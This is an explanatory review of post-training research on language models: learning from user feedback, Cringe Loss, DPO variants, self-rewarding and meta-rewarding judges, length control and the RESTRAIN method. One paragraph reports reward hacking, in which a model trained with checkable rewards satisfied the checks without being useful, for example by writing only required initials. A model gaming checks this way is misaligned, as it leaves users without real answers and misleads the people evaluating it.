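Xu returned to the subject as joint second author of *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which argues that models should learn from everyday use instead of relying on specially collected ratings. It draws on WildChat, a collection of more than a million conversations between the public and ChatGPT. Jin and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the users' messages. In about 27%, the user tried an earlier request again with some feedback, such as "Could you provide more details?", while only 1.25% were praise.

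Their first method, User-Guided Rewrites, has a model revise a disappointing reply using the user's next message. The revision and the original become the preferred and rejected replies in a pair for DPO training. The second method, User-Based Rewards, also works for requests that received no feedback. A model summarizes each user's tastes from past conversations, such as a liking for statistics. It then writes 64 replies to a request, a reward model scores them using that summary, and the highest and lowest scorers form the pair.

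The team trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and compared its replies with ChatGPT's original ones, using OpenAI's o3 to judge which reply each user would prefer. Llama won 32.5% of the comparisons before training and 52.0% after training on User-Guided Rewrites. A version trained on fresh replies written without the users' feedback won 46.3%, so the feedback itself added about six of the 19.5 points gained. In a study with ten people, participants preferred the two trained models to the original Llama in 72.6% and 74.0% of comparisons.

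Bad feedback was still a problem. The gain in the user-based test was 23.4 points when filters removed poor requests and unhelpful rewrites, but 2.5 points without the filters. Variety also helped, as data from 1,268 users worked better than the same amount from ten.

All of this evidence comes from stored or simulated conversations. The team replaced ChatGPT's replies in the training data with new ones from Llama, to avoid training on another company's output, so some users' complaints may not fit the replies they now follow. For reasoning, the team simulated users who pointed out which step of a maths solution was wrong, and average accuracy on four tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. Jin and colleagues believe that a deployed model would improve much more if it kept learning from its own users, but they have not tested this. Such a model would also encourage trolls to keep using it.

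## Experiments on training with preferences

Ordinary training teaches a model to imitate good replies, but a thumbs down only marks a reply as bad. One simple way to learn from it is unlikelihood training, which lowers the probability p of each token in the bad reply by adding −log(1 − p) to the loss that training minimizes. But the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to one, so lowering one raises others, and the formula doesn't control which. Some of the probability can go to a rare or meaningless token that is no better.

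### The Cringe Loss

Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The Cringe Loss*, dealt with this by choosing a replacement for each bad token. Xu was one of the six authors. A language model gives every possible next token a score before it turns the scores into probabilities. The method takes the few highest-scoring tokens other than the bad one and draws one of them at random, favouring higher scores. It then trains the model to score the bad token below this alternative, by reducing

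loss = log(1 + exp(s⁻ − s⁺))

Here s⁻ is the bad token's score and s⁺ is the alternative's. If the bad token scores 3 and the alternative scores 2, the loss is about 1.31. If training lowers the bad token's score to 0 and leaves the alternative's at 2, the loss falls to about 0.13 and can't fall much further. The model still learns from good replies by imitation. Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge that the method only works with a model that already writes fairly well, because the alternatives come from the model itself.

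The team tested the Cringe Loss on a 400-million-parameter BlenderBot, using toxic Wikipedia comments as the user's messages. The original model replied safely to 59.4% of them, compared with 86.7% after unlikelihood training and 94.5% after one round of training with the Cringe Loss. The team then had a safety classifier label the improved model's own replies and also trained on those, which raised the rate to 99.9%. The same classifier scored the test, which may have inflated this final gain. A check with a different tool also favoured the Cringe Loss. Meta later used the method in BlenderBot 3x.

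### Training on pairs

Developers more often collect preference pairs, in which someone has compared two responses to the same prompt. In 2023 there were two main ways to use them. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning method, meaning that the model tries out responses and learns from the rewards they earn. Developers first train a reward model on the pairs, and PPO then makes high-scoring responses more likely. DPO skips the reward model and trains on the pairs directly. For a winning response w and a losing response l, it reduces

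loss = −log σ(β[log(p(w)/p₀(w)) − log(p(l)/p₀(l))])

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The model being trained gives a response the probability p, and a frozen copy from before training gives it p₀. The two are equal at the start of training, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the loss drops to 0.31 once the winner's log-probability has risen by 10 relative to the loser's.

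Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, adapted the Cringe Loss to pairs. Their Pairwise Cringe Loss starts from the margin between the two responses:

M = log p(w) − log p(l)

It then multiplies the ordinary Cringe Loss by a gate:

g = σ((b − M)/τ)

The setting b determines how large a margin is enough, and τ determines how gradually the gate closes. In the first round of the main experiment, b was −10 and τ was 10. If the model still prefers the loser, with M = −5, the gate is about 0.38. If it strongly prefers the winner, with M = 20, the gate is about 0.05. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the model still gets wrong or only narrowly gets right. A gate that switches abruptly between on and off did worse.

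The published code averages the log-probabilities over the tokens in each response, whereas the equation adds them up. The averages for two responses usually differ by far less than 10, so with these settings, the code's gate would stay near 0.27 for most pairs and hardly distinguish between them. If the experiments used this code, the gate may explain less of the result than one would expect from the equation.

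### Iterative DPO and the AlpacaFarm test

Human preference pairs run out, but a reward model can label as many new ones as needed. Xu and colleagues trained in four steps:

1. Train the model on the human preference pairs.
2. Have the improved model write four responses to each of a set of new prompts.
3. Score the responses with a reward model, and pair the best with the worst.
4. Train again on the human pairs and the new ones together.

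Nothing here depends on the Cringe Loss. The team also ran the steps with DPO in its place and called the result Iterative DPO.

They compared the methods on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for training models to follow instructions. All of them started from a Llama model with 7 billion parameters that had learned from 10,000 example answers, and used 10,000 human preference pairs. The second round added 20,000 prompts without answers. A model judge then compared each system's responses to 805 prompts with those of an older OpenAI model, Davinci-003. These are the win rates, averaged over three training runs:

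| Method | One round | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Cringe Loss, treating winners as good and losers as bad | 45.9% | 47.7% |
| DPO | 50.2% | 53.6% (Iterative DPO) |
| Pairwise Cringe Loss | 52.0% | 54.7% |

The PPO model, which Xu and colleagues took from AlpacaFarm's creators, had a win rate of 48.5%. Their headline comparison puts Pairwise Cringe at 54.7% and DPO at 50.2%, but only Pairwise Cringe had a second round of training. With equal rounds, Pairwise Cringe leads by 1.8 points after one round and 1.1 after two. The 1.1-point lead is about nine prompts out of 805. Changing b from −10 to 0 also lowered Pairwise Cringe's first-round win rate by 1.1 points, so careful tuning could account for a lead of this size. The benefit of a second round is better supported, since it improved every method they tried it on.

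Later work adopted Iterative DPO instead of Pairwise Cringe. Xu's group used Iterative DPO for self-rewarding models the following month, and the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) covers it as a separate method. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) gives some reason not to expect much from a new formula. It compared 20 variants of DPO on school maths problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and none was significantly better than the plain version.

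For problems with checkable answers, reinforcement learning has since overtaken DPO. A program can verify the answer to a maths problem, so developers need neither a reward model nor preference pairs. *PaperGym* (2026) calls this approach the dominant way of training models to reason after pretraining. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says its developers chose it partly to avoid the errors of a reward model. In the comparison of DPO variants, reinforcement learning scored 58.0% and plain DPO 49.8%. But with a model a third the size, it fell slightly behind the best methods that train on fixed data, and it cost 46 times as much.

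Checkable rewards also have problems. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), an industrial report, describes a team that tried DPO on instructions with strict requirements. Compliance did not improve, and answers grew about 1.5 times longer. Reinforcement learning raised compliance quickly, but the model learned to satisfy the checks without being useful. In one case, it wrote only the initials the prompt required and did not answer the question.

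DPO is still used alongside reinforcement learning. The models in *OLMo-Detect* (2026) went through fine-tuning, DPO and then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The two methods have also become less distinct. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) cites Xu and colleagues' result on repeated rounds and updates the model that generates DPO's responses more often, up to every training step.

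### Models that judge their own responses

In Xu and colleagues' version of Iterative DPO, the reward model was fixed, so it could not improve as the language model did. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues removed the reward model and had the language model judge its own responses. They argued that superhuman AI would need superhuman feedback, which a reward model trained on human preferences may be unable to give.

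The researchers fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to judge answers. The model then wrote four responses to each new prompt and scored them out of five, with a point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It scored every response three times to reduce chance variation. The best and worst responses formed a pair for DPO, and the improved model repeated the process.

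The table shows the model's results as training progressed. The win rate is against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 prompts and uses GPT-4 as the judge. The next column shows how often the model ranked two responses in the same order as people did.

| Model | Win rate | Agreement with people | Average response length |
|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 9.94% | 78.7% | 1,092 characters |
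| After one round of self-rewarding | 15.38% | 80.4% | 1,552 characters |
| After two rounds | 20.44% | 81.7% | 2,552 characters |

Yuan and colleagues called this a "virtuous circle", in which a better model becomes a better judge, though they expected the improvement to level off. The evidence for better judging is modest. A model trained without the 1,630 judging examples agreed with people 65.1% of the time. Adding those examples raised agreement by 13.6 points, and two rounds of self-rewarding raised it by only three more. Reasoning hardly improved, and accuracy on school maths problems fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. The authors also compared responses to 50 prompts without knowing which model wrote them, and their judgments followed the same trend as GPT-4's. They called the results preliminary and had not tested safety.

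After the first stage, the model had no direct training in judging. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), which Xu co-wrote, added this by having the model judge its own judgments. The model wrote 11 judgments of each response. For each prompt, the team took the response whose scores varied most, and the model compared its judgments of that response in pairs to decide which followed the scoring rules better. The best and worst judgments also became a preference pair, so DPO could train the model in judging as well as in writing responses.

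Over four rounds, the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. Self-rewarding without the extra step of judging the judgments reached 35.5% under the same conditions, so that step accounts for about four of the 16.5 points gained. On Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult prompts, the model scored 29.1% with the extra step and 27.3% without it, with margins of error of about two points each.

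The new judge also developed biases. When comparing two judgments, the model initially chose the one with the higher score 63% of the time, but this rose to 98% after a round of training. Average scores climbed from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, leaving little room to tell good responses from better ones. The team trained the judge only in the first two rounds and named its biases as a major limitation.

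### Long answers and weak judges

People and model judges both tend to prefer longer answers. This casts some doubt on the first self-rewarding result, because the win rate doubled while the responses more than doubled in length, and the win rate was not corrected for length. Yuan and colleagues noted that length may have contributed. Meta-Rewarding controlled length during training by choosing the shortest of the responses with nearly the top score as the winner. Its final responses averaged 2,003 characters, against 2,005 for self-rewarding with the same control, so length does not explain the difference between them.

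Xu was last author of *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), which argues that many prompts have no correct length. A request for information about a tennis player could call for two sentences or several pages. The team therefore added a word limit to each test prompt and counted any answer over the limit as a loss. GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit almost half the time.

To train models to follow length limits, the researchers altered existing preference pairs. If the preferred response was longer, they added a limit that only the shorter one met and reversed the preference. They also kept pairs with a limit that both responses met, so that quality still counted. After DPO on this data, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model broke 7.1% of the limits, compared with 65.8% after ordinary DPO. The researchers also showed that AlpacaEval's length correction is imperfect, since they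 could move one model's corrected score between 23% and 29% by asking it for longer or shorter answers.

Length is less of a concern in tests with right and wrong answers, and self-rewarding has done worse on those. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, a study from outside Meta, tried it on two models a tenth of the size Yuan and colleagues used. These are average accuracies on five tests of science, common sense and maths:

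| Model | Before self-rewarding | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 80.24% | 80.99% | 80.71% |
| Llama 2 | 49.35% | 48.00% | 40.08% |

Llama 2 rose to 59.35% when it had an outside reward model and the correct answers to help it rank responses, which suggests that the weakness was in the judging and not in DPO. Wang and colleagues tested a slightly different method from Yuan and colleagues. In their main experiment, a response scored well if the model's probability of writing it had risen since the start. When they asked the models for written scores, as Yuan and colleagues had, performance fell from the first round. Their results are good evidence that small models judge themselves poorly, but do not show how a larger model would do on the same tests.

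Wang and colleagues tried to fix this by comparing the model's rankings with those of its previous version and learning less when the two disagreed. This raised Llama 3 to 83.37% but Llama 2 only to 50.51%, barely above where it started. A later theoretical paper, *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), offers guarantees that repeated self-rewarding can overcome a poor starting model. But its training procedure bases the reward on the model's own probabilities, so the theory describes a different setup from a judge that writes out its reasons and a score.

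### RESTRAIN

Reinforcement learning with checkable answers avoids relying on an unreliable judge, but someone has to supply the answers. In *RESTRAIN*, Yu, Su and colleagues (2025) tried to train models without supplied answers. They expect models to eventually face problems for which people have no definite answers. Xu is joint last author of the paper, which the machine learning conference ICLR accepted for 2026.

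The usual substitute for known correct answers is a vote, in which the model attempts a problem many times and training treats the most common answer as correct. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found that this can at first match training with known answers. But the model may then learn to give consistent answers rather than correct ones, and its performance can collapse.

RESTRAIN builds on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that makes an attempt more likely if it earns a higher reward than the average for its group. RESTRAIN gives each answer credit according to how common it is, whereas a simple vote gives all the credit to the most common answer. If eight of 16 attempts give the answer 12, six give 15 and two give 9, then 15 still gets some credit and 9 gets little. If no answer appears at least three times, RESTRAIN treats them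 all as wrong and makes every attempt less likely. It also gives less weight to problems on which the original model's answers were inconsistent.

Yu and colleagues trained two models on 14,000 maths problems and averaged their accuracy on six tests:

| Training | Qwen3-4B | OctoThinker-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 19.2% |
| Best earlier method without answers | 43.1% | 32.8% |
| RESTRAIN | 51.0% | 35.8% |
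| GRPO with correct answers | 51.4% | 39.6% |

The main result is that, on Qwen, RESTRAIN nearly tied on average with training on correct answers. It trailed on all four maths tests, by an average of 2.9 points, and led on both science tests. Yu and colleagues suggest that training on correct answers encouraged the model to specialize too narrowly in maths, which is plausible but untested. The abstract reports a gain of up to 140.7% over an earlier voting method, which comes from a maths competition where RESTRAIN scored 6.5% and the earlier method scored 2.7%.

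The first change, weighting the answers, matters most. Without it, training collapsed and Qwen scored 37.5%, slightly below its starting point. Without the penalty for scattered answers, Qwen scored 42.1%. Results also depended on the size of that penalty and the number of votes that triggered it. Developers would probably need some problems with known answers to choose these settings, even if training uses none.

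It is also unclear how widely the method would work. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, studied simpler rewards that don't require known answers, such as majority votes. These helped Qwen models in fields that their pretraining had covered well, but not Llama models, which tended to memorize. A small Llama model did improve after first being trained on worked reasoning. RESTRAIN substantially improved OctoThinker, a Llama model with extra training of this general kind, but it still trailed training with known answers by more than Qwen did. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, notes that although such safeguards make a model less likely to reinforce its own mistakes, the reward still comes from the model's own answers.
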